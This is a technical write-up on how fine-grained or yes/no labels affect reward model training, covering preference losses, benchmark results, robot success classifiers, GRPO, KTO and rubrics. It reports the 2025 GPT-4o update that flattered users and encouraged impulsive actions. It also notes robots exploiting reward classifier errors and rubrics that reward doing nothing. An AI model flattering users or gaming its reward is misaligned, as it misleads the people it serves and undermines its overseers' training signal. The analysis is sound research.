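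For "better", this gives 2 × 0.31 = 0.63, which has the same effect as including the pair twice in the data. Repetition gives a strong preference more influence when it conflicts with other pairs, but it doesn't require a larger gap.

A soft label treats the strength as a probability p that the preferred answer really is better:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p \ln F(s) - (1-p) \ln F(-s)$$

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 as possible values for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better". For "better", the loss is 0.85 × 0.31 + 0.15 × 1.31 = 0.46. The loss is lowest when F(s) = p, so each label sets a target for the gap.

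Afsharrad and colleagues' own method applies the ordered logit to the gap between two answers. For strength k, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ordered}} = -\ln\left[F(\theta_{k+1} - s) - F(\theta_k - s)\right]$$

where θₖ and θₖ₊₁ are the thresholds on either side of that strength, and the highest strength has no upper threshold. Unlike the margins, weights and probabilities in the other losses, the thresholds are learned from the data. Suppose they are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. "Better" then covers gaps from 1.5 to 2.5, has a probability of 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20, and gives a loss of 1.63.

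The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two answers' scores apart when the gap between them is 1. The last column gives the gap at which the loss for a "slightly better" label stops pushing.

| Loss | Slightly better | Better | Much better | "Slightly better" stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Never |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Never |
| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 | Never |
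| Soft label | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Ordered logit | 0 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

If the gap between two answers' rewards is already too large, a soft label or an ordered logit reduces it. The plain, margin and scaled losses always push the gap wider, even when the answers differ only trivially. Discarding weak preferences therefore does little harm with a plain loss, which treats them like strong ones anyway, but it removes useful evidence when training with a soft label or an ordered logit.

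### Do the reward models rank answers better?

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same data with a 70-billion-parameter model. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher reward. The plain and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When training started from a model already fitted to 0–4 helpfulness scores, the plain loss scored 92.7%, the margin loss 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%.

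Using preference strength raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points in three of the four comparisons with the plain loss. Each accuracy has a sampling error of at least half a point on a benchmark of this size, so the evidence for a benefit is moderate at best. A model trained on the helpfulness scores alone reached 93.0%, higher than any of the three models trained from scratch on preferences. This suggests that absolute scores and graded preferences are about equally useful in this dataset and complement each other.

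The Llama 2 developers found that margins improved accuracy mainly on pairs with a clear difference. Margins also made the model's rewards more extreme, and the rewards tended to split into a high group and a low group. This happens because the margin keeps the loss pushing the two rewards in a pair apart after they already differ widely. When the rewards differ by 3, the gradient on that gap has a size of 0.50 with a margin of 3, but only 0.05 without a margin.

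Afsharrad and colleagues tested more losses, using three smaller models (7 to 8 billion parameters), two datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench), for 12 settings in all. They tried an ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, so that "much better" means the same whichever answer wins, and another with separate thresholds for the two directions. They also tried the all-threshold loss with separate thresholds. The averages below are calculated from their results.

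| Loss | RM-Bench, average | RewardBench, average | Best in how many of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit performed best overall, by one to two points. But both methods with separate thresholds did worse on average than the margin and scaled losses, so learning the thresholds does not help by itself. Symmetry probably helps because it halves the number of thresholds and rules out a spurious preference for whichever answer comes first.

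Each result comes from a single training run, and runs can differ by as much as the methods do. In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved some of the training labels up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.8% with three quarters moved and 84.6% with all moved. Moving more labels can't plausibly have improved accuracy, so swings of two or three points between runs may be common.

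The paper describes these errors as systematic, but each label was equally likely to move up or down. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates small errors that cancel out on average. It doesn't cover labellers who consistently exaggerate. Replacing labels with random ones did more harm, and accuracy fell to 75.7% when half the labels were random.

The 12 settings leave out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't test whether recording preference strength is worthwhile. Afsharrad and colleagues made that comparison once, with Llama and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the reward model trained with the plain loss misranked 433 pairs, and the one trained with the symmetric ordered logit misranked 282. The apparent gain is large, but the second count is hard to reconcile with the main results. It amounts to an error rate of 9.4% on the benchmark, while the main results give the same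 method an average accuracy of only 84.3% over the four categories.

The plain model also made larger mistakes, scoring the wrong answer 3.8 higher on average when it preferred it, compared with 0.5 for the ordered logit. Both losses measure reward gaps in units of the labeller's noise, so the plain model was overconfident. However, the ordered logit was trained with a penalty on large rewards, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this penalty from that of the graded labels.

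Benchmarks like these also don't measure how good a language model becomes when trained on the rewards. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a reward model fitted to the paper's new data raised its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark for chat models, from 62.4 to 87.0. Training with the older reward model from Wang and colleagues raised it to 80.7. The two reward models learned from different data, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to how either of them used preference strength.

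### Predicting the strength itself

A model with thresholds can predict how strong a preference will be, as well as which answer wins. HelpSteer3 has seven preference levels, counting both directions and "no preference". On its validation data, the symmetric ordered logit predicted the exact level in about 55% of cases and came within one level in about 85%.

On the HelpSteer2 test set, the ordered logit predicted the exact preference level in only 29.7% of cases and came within one level in 72.5%. Always guessing "no preference" would come within one level 55% of the time, because 55% of all HelpSteer2 pairs have either no overall preference or a slight one. The ordered logit clearly beats that baseline, but by less than the 72.5% figure alone might suggest.

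Afsharrad and colleagues also added thresholds to reward models already trained with the other losses. The best of these came within one level in 48.7% of cases, worse than the constant guess. They conclude that a model has to learn rewards and thresholds together. The poor result may instead come from fitting the thresholds to reward gaps on the training pairs, which are often larger than the gaps on new pairs. The margin model came within one level on 77.8% of its training pairs. The ordered logit has the same problem to a lesser extent, since it came within one level on 95.7% of its training pairs.

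As with scores for single items, the ordered logit needs a penalty to keep its parameters from growing without limit. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained without one, the thresholds and the reward gaps between chosen and rejected answers grew throughout training. A penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds stopped this growth. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled early in training. With λ = 0.1, they moved in jumps before settling, and the researchers excluded models saved during these jumps because their rewards were less reliable.

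The penalty pulls the thresholds towards zero, and the rewards shrink with them, which makes labellers look noisier than they are. The learned distances between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" therefore depend partly on λ. A designer who wants to use these distances to measure how people use the scale should check that they stay in proportion when λ changes.

### A finer label as a less noisy one

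Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why strength should help. They define the true preference z for a pair as the share of the population that prefers the first answer. A label is a number between 0 and 1, and the theory makes one assumption about it:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = z$$

The assumption is that the labels for a pair are right on average, whatever scale people use. The training loss is the soft-label loss with p = Z. This loss is linear in the label, so its expected value is the same for every scale that meets the assumption. With unlimited data, binary and finer labels would therefore lead to the same reward model, and any advantage of finer labels comes from less noise in a limited dataset.

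Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. On a three-level scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, a label has the same mean of 0.8 if it is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. On a five-level scale with steps of 0.25, it can be 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.75 with probability 0.8. If a label with mean z takes only two levels, a below z and b above it, its variance is (z − a)(b − z).

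| Scale | Levels used | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0 and 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Three levels | 0.5 and 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Five levels | 0.75 and 1 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 |

Replacing each 0.5 with the result of a coin toss would turn the three-level labels into binary ones. The share of 1s would be 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8, as before. The three-level label is thus the conditional expectation of the binary label, meaning the average of the binary labels it could become. The binary label adds only the noise of the coin. Liu and colleagues prove that removing such noise never increases the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random patterns. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee for new data, but the theorem doesn't quantify the improvement.

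They tested the theory with two small language models. A much larger reward model acted as an oracle, supplying the true preference for each pair, and a program drew the labels from those preferences. The five levels in this experiment were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs, on new pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, which contains different kinds of data.

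| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| The oracle's exact preference | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, adding a third level raised both models' scores by about 3.5 points. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. The third level also brought the largest gain in the earlier calculation of Fisher information. The differences within the original dataset are no larger than the variation between runs.

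### Do people's labels meet the assumption?

The program that drew the labels was designed so that they were right on average. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption that human labels are also right on average by appealing to the wisdom of the crowd. When 787 people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. But those people were all estimating the same quantity, and labellers who rate the strength of a preference may not be estimating the share of people who would agree with them.

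In Whitfill and Slocum's example of a corrected spelling mistake, almost everyone would prefer the corrected answer, so z is close to 1. But a sensible labeller would call that answer "slightly better", which this scheme converts to 0.75, so the average is wrong however many people answer. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the first answer. This would make the numbers consistent with the theory, but labellers would then be predicting other people's choices instead of recording how much better the answer is.

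Even labels that are right on average may help less than the experiment suggests. In the five-level example, every label is 0.75 or 1, so every labeller prefers the first answer. But a true preference of 0.8 means that one person in five prefers the second. The program's labellers, in effect, all know the population's opinion and differ only in how they round it. If people report their own opinions, some labels will fall below 0.5 and the variance will be larger. In the extreme case where people use only the two ends of the scale, a five-level label has the same variance as a binary one.

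This explains why the gains predicted by the theory seem so large. For a pair with z = 0.8, the variances imply that one three-level label is worth 2.7 binary labels and one five-level label is worth 16. In the Fisher calculation, where each person forms a separate noisy impression, even an exact report of that impression would be worth only about two binary labels for such a pair. The low agreement in HelpSteer2 suggests that human labellers are closer to the Fisher case, so the accuracies in the table are best read as an upper limit on what finer labels can add.

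Errors that most people share are a different problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Linda, a former student activist. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Labels that reflect this mistake can match the population's preference exactly, and so satisfy Liu and colleagues' assumption, but a reward model trained on them will still learn the mistake.

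Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely each choice is to reflect such a bias, and lower the rationality parameter β for suspicious choices so that those choices count for less. They report that language models trained this way choose the biased answer less often. Their tests used simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four by default, so it is unclear how much the method would help with ordinary labellers.

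### Ties

A tie is the simplest extra level, and developers disagree about whether to allow it. Wang and colleagues left it out to stop labellers from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. Labellers could reject both answers as invalid, but otherwise had to choose. Averaging the votes still produced ties, because the average of two "slightly better" votes for one answer and one for the other rounds to no preference. Wang and colleagues removed these pairs as unreliable.

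Liu and colleagues would keep ties. Their scheme gives a tie the value 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. The model can therefore learn from ties where reward differences should be small, which it cannot learn from untied pairs with a plain loss.

To test this, they trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Raising the share from 0% to 25% increased accuracy on the same dataset from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. It also brought the predicted probabilities much closer to the oracle's. Results on RewardBench showed no clear pattern. Llama scored between 75% and 78% for every share from 0% to 75%. Gemma did best with 25% ties, but with 50% and 75% it did slightly worse than with none. Training only on ties failed, as expected, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same reward.

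This experiment kept the number of pairs fixed, so each tie replaced an informative comparison. But if a project has already collected ties, dropping them leaves it with less data, so even a small benefit would be a reason to keep them.

An older approach, the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, gives ties their own probability. It adds a number λ of at least 1 to the Bradley-Terry formula, unrelated to the penalty above:

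$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + \lambda e^{R(\tau_2)}} = F(s - \ln \lambda)$$

With λ = 2 and equal rewards, each answer wins with probability 1/3, and they tie with probability 1/3. Liu and colleagues reject this model partly because λ needs tuning and five levels would require several such parameters. But the right-hand side is an ordered logit with thresholds at −ln λ and ln λ, so Afsharrad and colleagues' symmetric model extends it to more levels, with thresholds learned during training.

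### When scores and preferences disagree

The labellers for HelpSteer2 scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-level scale before they compared the two answers. Overall, the two kinds of judgement agree. The correlation between the preference and the difference in scores is 0.90, and 93.4% of strong preferences go with a difference of three or four points. The same people gave both judgements one after the other, though, so some of this agreement may come from a wish to be consistent.

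Disagreements between the scores and the preferences are concentrated among close pairs. About 27% of pairs received equal helpfulness scores, but labellers still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of these, or about 12% of all pairs. In another 7.4%, the scores differed but the averaged preference was a tie, which Wang and colleagues attribute to disagreement between labellers.

So neither kind of judgement is just a more detailed version of the other. Wang and colleagues also tried converting scores into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, and report that reward models trained on these preferences were comparatively poor. They suspect that people apply different expectations when they judge answers one at a time.

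### When several people judge the same item

Projects that collect several labels per item usually average them. Kagrecha and colleagues tested whether a more sophisticated way of combining labels would do better, and found that it depends on the number of levels. They had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and merged levels to create five-point and binary versions. They then predicted the answers of 19 of these people from those of up to 20 others, using either a regularised average or a small neural network trained to combine the answers.

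With binary answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers. With five-point answers, it needed 44% fewer people than averaging did, and with 11-point answers, 54% fewer. Kagrecha and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the share of people on the positive side of the scale, which is closer to what a reward model learns from comparisons. By that measure, the network needed 29% fewer people with five-point answers and 36% fewer with 11-point answers.

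Averaging to estimate how many people score an item at least 3 uses only whether each score reaches 3, not how far above or below 3 it is. A network that has learned each person's scoring habits can use that distance. If a usually harsh person gives a 2, other people will probably give high scores, whereas a 0 from the same person suggests that the item is bad. Binary answers don't record this distance, so a better method has little extra information to use.

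With finer labels, better aggregation is therefore worthwhile when the same people judge many items, so that the network can learn their habits, and when a larger group judges some of the items to provide training targets. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 items. Averaging 20 people's scores takes 200,000 judgements. Using the network takes 14 people per item plus 20 extra people on 1,000 training items, or 160,000 judgements. On the same assumptions, the network requires six fewer judgements per item but 20,000 extra for training, so it reduces the total only beyond about 3,300 items.

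Preference datasets rarely meet these conditions. HelpSteer2 has three to five labels per pair, and large projects use many labellers who each see only a fraction of the items. Kagrecha and colleagues did not test data with such gaps, and they used survey questions rather than pairs of answers. A project could come closer to meeting the conditions by giving a small, stable team overlapping sets of pairs, which would also help it learn separate thresholds for each labeller.

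## When are yes/no labels the better choice?

People who prefer yes/no labels usually say the labels are quick to give, have a clear meaning when a task has a real pass mark, don't require labellers to agree on what separates a 3 from a 4, and can be given by a product's users while using it.

The first reason is weak, since scores took hardly any longer to give than yes/no labels in the button study. The third is only partly true, because people in that study also differed in where they set the threshold between "good" and "bad". A better reason to use yes/no labels is that the task has a real pass mark, and the clearest examples come from robot learning.

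### Success labels for robots

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to do tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard. Their system, HIL-SERL, takes its reward from a success classifier, a neural network that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. To train the classifier, an operator steers the arm by remote control for about five minutes, collecting about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier then supplies the labels during training, with a positive reward for success and zero otherwise.

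The operator can assign yes/no labels this quickly because they only have to identify when the card is in the slot. Every earlier moment counts as a failure and every later one as a success. With a ten-point scale, someone would have to choose a level for each moment.

The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate, but even rare errors matter. If it labeled 1% of failure images as successes, and these errors were independent, a failed attempt of 100 images would earn a reward 63% of the time. Real errors cluster in particular situations, which a robot can learn to seek out, so Luo and colleagues collect extra examples where the classifier goes wrong.

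All 12 skills that Luo and colleagues trained reached a 100% success rate, most within 2.5 hours. Policies that imitated the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. But the robot learned from more than success labels. It started with 20 to 30 human demonstrations for each task, and for nearly all tasks an operator corrected it during training. Without such help, a robot that never completes the task by chance would receive only rewards of zero. Luo and colleagues also did not test a finer reward, so the result shows that yes/no labels can be sufficient, but not that they are better.

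The robots became fast as well as reliable, taking 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation. People didn't have to label speed, because later rewards count for less. With a discount of 1% per step, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61, and one after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

*Res-HIL* (2026), a later project by another group, shows that what counts as success can still be open to interpretation. In its experiments, HIL-SERL reached final success rates of 100%, 94% and 84% on three insertion tasks and 0% on two cable tasks. The 84% would have been 100% if the researchers had counted attempts in which the robot pushed a lid through its opening without following the prescribed sequence. A classifier that scores single images cannot enforce such a sequence if the lid looks the same at the end. The paper's new method, which improves a pretrained policy with human interventions,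 reached at least 88% on all five tasks. This shows that the cable tasks were learnable, but not whether HIL-SERL's reward caused its failures.

### From one label per episode to a measure of progress

At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, use one success label for each whole episode. People provide these labels. If T is the last step of the episode, the reward at step t is

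$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where C is a large constant. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards from any moment in an episode. In successful episodes, this sum is minus the number of steps left.

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt, and the value function predicts that it will finish in 80 more steps. Ten steps later, the prediction is 60. The robot has come 20 steps closer to the end in 10 steps, so its actions were 10 steps better than expected. This difference is the advantage of the actions. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the prediction had risen to 100, the advantage would have been −30.

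The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with each action labeled by whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot works on its own, it receives the label for above-threshold actions. The method turns a yes/no label for the episode into a running measure of progress, then turns that measure into a yes/no label for each action.

| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
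|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 | Success above 90%, 50% more items per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 alone, 360 with human corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up | 600 | 97% success |

The collar task is the strongest evidence for success labels. The shirt started in a position from which the earlier policy often failed, and the robot received no corrections or new demonstrations. About 1,200 labels, which can carry at most 1,200 bits, were enough to remove a specific mistake. However, the policy was already very skilled at the start, because the model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The length of each episode also provided information without any labelling.

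### When every label in a group is the same

Language models often train without a value function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, generates several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For mathematics and code, the reward is often a yes/no label from a program that checks the answer.

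If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets a value of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every value is zero and the group contributes no gradient. The same happens if all eight are right. With independent answers and a success rate of p, the share of groups of size n with identical labels is

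$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate | Identical labels in groups of 8 | Identical labels in groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |

At a success rate of 5%, the model has to generate about three groups of eight answers, or 24 in total, for each group it can learn from. HIL-SERL avoids the worst of this problem by drawing half of each training batch from human demonstrations and corrections.

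A finer score would separate some of the failures, but it can also make training respond to noise. Suppose seven wrong answers get a score of 2 and the eighth gets a 3. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth answer a value of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. This is useful if the eighth answer really is closer to a solution. But if the scorer just happened to be a little more generous with it, the model learns from noise, whereas yes/no labels would have marked all eight answers wrong and left the model unchanged.

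### Learning from single answers

A chatbot user usually sees only one answer at a time, so a thumbs up doesn't fit training methods that need pairs of answers. One such method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, without fitting a separate reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proposes a method that needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

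Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model now gives. With F as the logistic function again, the loss for one answer is

$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \left[1 - F(\beta(r - z_0))\right] & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U \left[1 - F(\beta(z_0 - r))\right] & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

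β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λs weight the two kinds of label. Suppose β is 0.5, both λs are 1, z₀ is 0.5 and r is 2, which means the answer is 7.4 times as likely as before. The loss is 0.32 if the answer is desirable and 0.68 if it is undesirable.

The reference point, z₀, discourages crude changes to the model. If raising the probability of a desirable answer also moves the model far from its starting point, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly falls. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what makes the answer desirable. Calculating z₀ exactly would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

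KTO also treats surprising labels differently from the usual logistic loss, −ln F. The table shows how strongly, in units of β, each loss pushes up the probability of an answer labelled desirable.

| β(r − z₀) | KTO | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In the first row, a labeller has approved an answer that the model has become unlikely to give. KTO gives this label almost no weight, which helps if the labeller clicked the wrong button but hurts if the label is correct and the answer is hard to learn. In one test, replacing KTO's curve with the logarithmic one lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 42.5%.

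Thumbs up and thumbs down rarely come in equal numbers, but the weights λ_D and λ_U can correct for this. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ_D 10 to 15 times as large as λ_U. They tested this by discarding 90% of the desirable answers from a dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rest with KTO still did better than one trained on the full set of pairs with DPO.

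### How KTO compares with pairwise methods

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the main judge. The gains varied by task. In one comparison, swapping DPO for KTO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.0% to 53.5%, but raised scores on tests of general knowledge and programming by less than one percentage point.

Most of these experiments derived their yes/no labels from comparisons rather than asking people for them. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair of answers and labelled the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. A poor answer that beat a worse one therefore counted as desirable, although a user might well have given it a thumbs down. Even when they used only one answer per prompt, its label came from a comparison. *Humanline* (2025) also splits pairs to compare KTO with DPO. These results show that a model can learn well from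 labels without knowing which answers were paired, but they don't show that people's own yes/no labels are as good as their comparisons.

When the data are already in pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better if the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions. They expect KTO to do better with noisy data, partly because of a theorem about contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. If the original model was more than 58 times as likely to give B as A, the best DPO policy still favours B. KTO's first update makes A relatively more likely, but so does DPO's, so the theorem compares DPO's best policy with only the first update of KTO.

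More recent results show little difference between the two methods on small models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives these average scores over eight kinds of task.

| Model | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.28 |

Neither method changed any score by more than 0.14, and all three models were slightly worse after KTO than before. With effects this small, the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of label is better for training.

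### Thumbs up and a flattering chatbot

The easiest yes/no labels to collect are the ones users give while using a product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

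This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, including some to the model's memory. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much that data contributed to the problem.

A finer scale probably would not have helped, because it would have measured users' liking for flattery more precisely without correcting for it. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for a candid answer and 0.8 for a flattering one, and users approve of the candid answer 70% of the time and the flattering one 90%. If the approval rate is added to the main reward with a weight above 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total. If users instead gave average scores of 7 and 9 out of 10, dividing by ten would give 0.7 and 0.9, and the totals would be the same.

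OpenAI's tests before the release suggest the same conclusion. The company gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The overall results seemed positive, but some expert testers, who were separate from these users and were not using a finer scale, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

The timing of the feedback may have mattered too. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who rates an answer right away can't know whether the advice was good. Labels that people give while using a product also come only from those who choose to click.

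A thumbs up doesn't show whether the user found the answer correct or merely pleasant, and neither does a single score out of ten. Separate questions about accuracy and tone would distinguish the two, if the user can judge accuracy.

### Yes/no answers about separate qualities

In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train reward models on yes/no answers about particular qualities of a response, such as clarity or accuracy, which they call principles. They chose yes/no labels because people disagree about what separates one score from the next, and they expected agreement to be even harder when scoring a single quality. For example, labellers may agree that an answer is concise but disagree on whether it is "very concise".

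The researchers found no dataset of this kind, so they made one from written comments on chatbot answers by more than 7,000 people. A language model extracted principles from each comment, marked each one as fulfilled, partly fulfilled or not fulfilled, and quoted the passage that supported its decision. Three volunteers checked 126 labels, and their majority verdict matched the model's label in 88.9% of cases. The volunteers agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.447, so people can still disagree on yes/no questions.

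Wang and colleagues dropped the 13.8% of principles marked "partly", and take the low figure as a sign that yes/no labels suit most principles. But people tend to comment on what strikes them, so labellers who had to answer the same list of questions about every response would probably meet more borderline cases. The team also kept only principles that all the annotators of a response had mentioned in similar terms, which reduced their number from 1.2 million to about 100,000.

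The resulting reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts yes or no. The reward is ln P(yes) − ln P(no), so a 90% probability of yes gives a reward of 2.20, and a 60% probability gives 0.41. Two answers that both deserve a yes can therefore get different rewards, which makes exact ties in group-based training unlikely. These differences are useful if the model is more confident of a yes for better answers, but its confidence can also reflect how familiar an answer looks.

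Wang and colleagues compared four versions, all based on the same 70-billion-parameter model and similar data.

| Labels used in training | Question in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | None | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes/no, many principles | Accuracy only | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes/no, many principles | Chosen for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

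The first two rows come closest to testing plain yes/no labels against comparisons. The yes/no model did slightly better, but JudgeBench has only a few hundred questions, so each result has a sampling error of about two points. The labels were also unusually clear, because an answer counted as helpful only if all three annotators called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and as unhelpful only if all three called it slightly helpful or not helpful.

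The last row looks much better partly because the researchers chose a suitable question for each category of the test, a hint that the preference model did not get. When the model is asked only about accuracy, its lead over the preference model on JudgeBench shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.0.

Wang and colleagues also used their approach to train a language model, Qwen3-32B. Its score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when the reward came from the preference model. However, the yes/no rewards came from a model that reasons in writing before it answers, while the preference model gives its reward immediately. The advantage may be due as much to the reasoning as to the labels.

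### How to combine the answers

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. The simplest way to turn several yes/no answers into a reward is to give each criterion a weight and add up the weights of the criteria that the response meets. The designer can also require a yes to every question, or set the reward to zero if the answer to one particular question is no.

For book stacking, a labeller could answer yes or no to whether the pile stands, whether its edges are flush and whether the covers are intact. In the table, these answers have weights of 3, 1 and 2. In the last column, the reward is zero if the covers are damaged, and otherwise only the first two weights count.

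| Attempt | Stands | Flush | Intact | Weighted sum | All required | Covers as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does nothing | No | No | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Crooked pile | Yes | No | Yes | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Neat pile, torn cover | Yes | Yes | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neat pile | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The weighted sum rewards the robot for doing nothing, because untouched books have intact covers. Requiring a yes on every question prevents this but treats a crooked pile as a complete failure. With the gate, the robot can't make up for damage by being neater, but it still earns reward for partial success.

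Physical Intelligence's raters judge several qualities of each episode, and the team combines these judgments into one success label for measuring success rates. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing weights when they train a language model. Each training prompt comes with one principle, which the model doesn't see. The model therefore does best by learning to satisfy common principles, so how often a principle appears is, in effect, its weight.

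A rubric can also use more than two levels per criterion. Wang and colleagues describe RewardAnything, a system in which language models give five-level scores on 200 criteria. It reached 62.6% on JudgeBench, compared with 81.4% for their own reasoning model. But RewardAnything has a quarter as many parameters, and its judgements depended heavily on which answer came first, so the gap doesn't show that five levels are too many for one criterion.

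### Three questions or eight levels

A set of m yes/no questions has 2ᵐ possible patterns of answers, so it can carry as many bits as one scale with 2ᵐ levels. Three questions, for example, can carry 3 bits, the same as an eight-level scale. People can still answer eight questions, but the equivalent scale would need 256 levels, far more than anyone can distinguish on a single quality.

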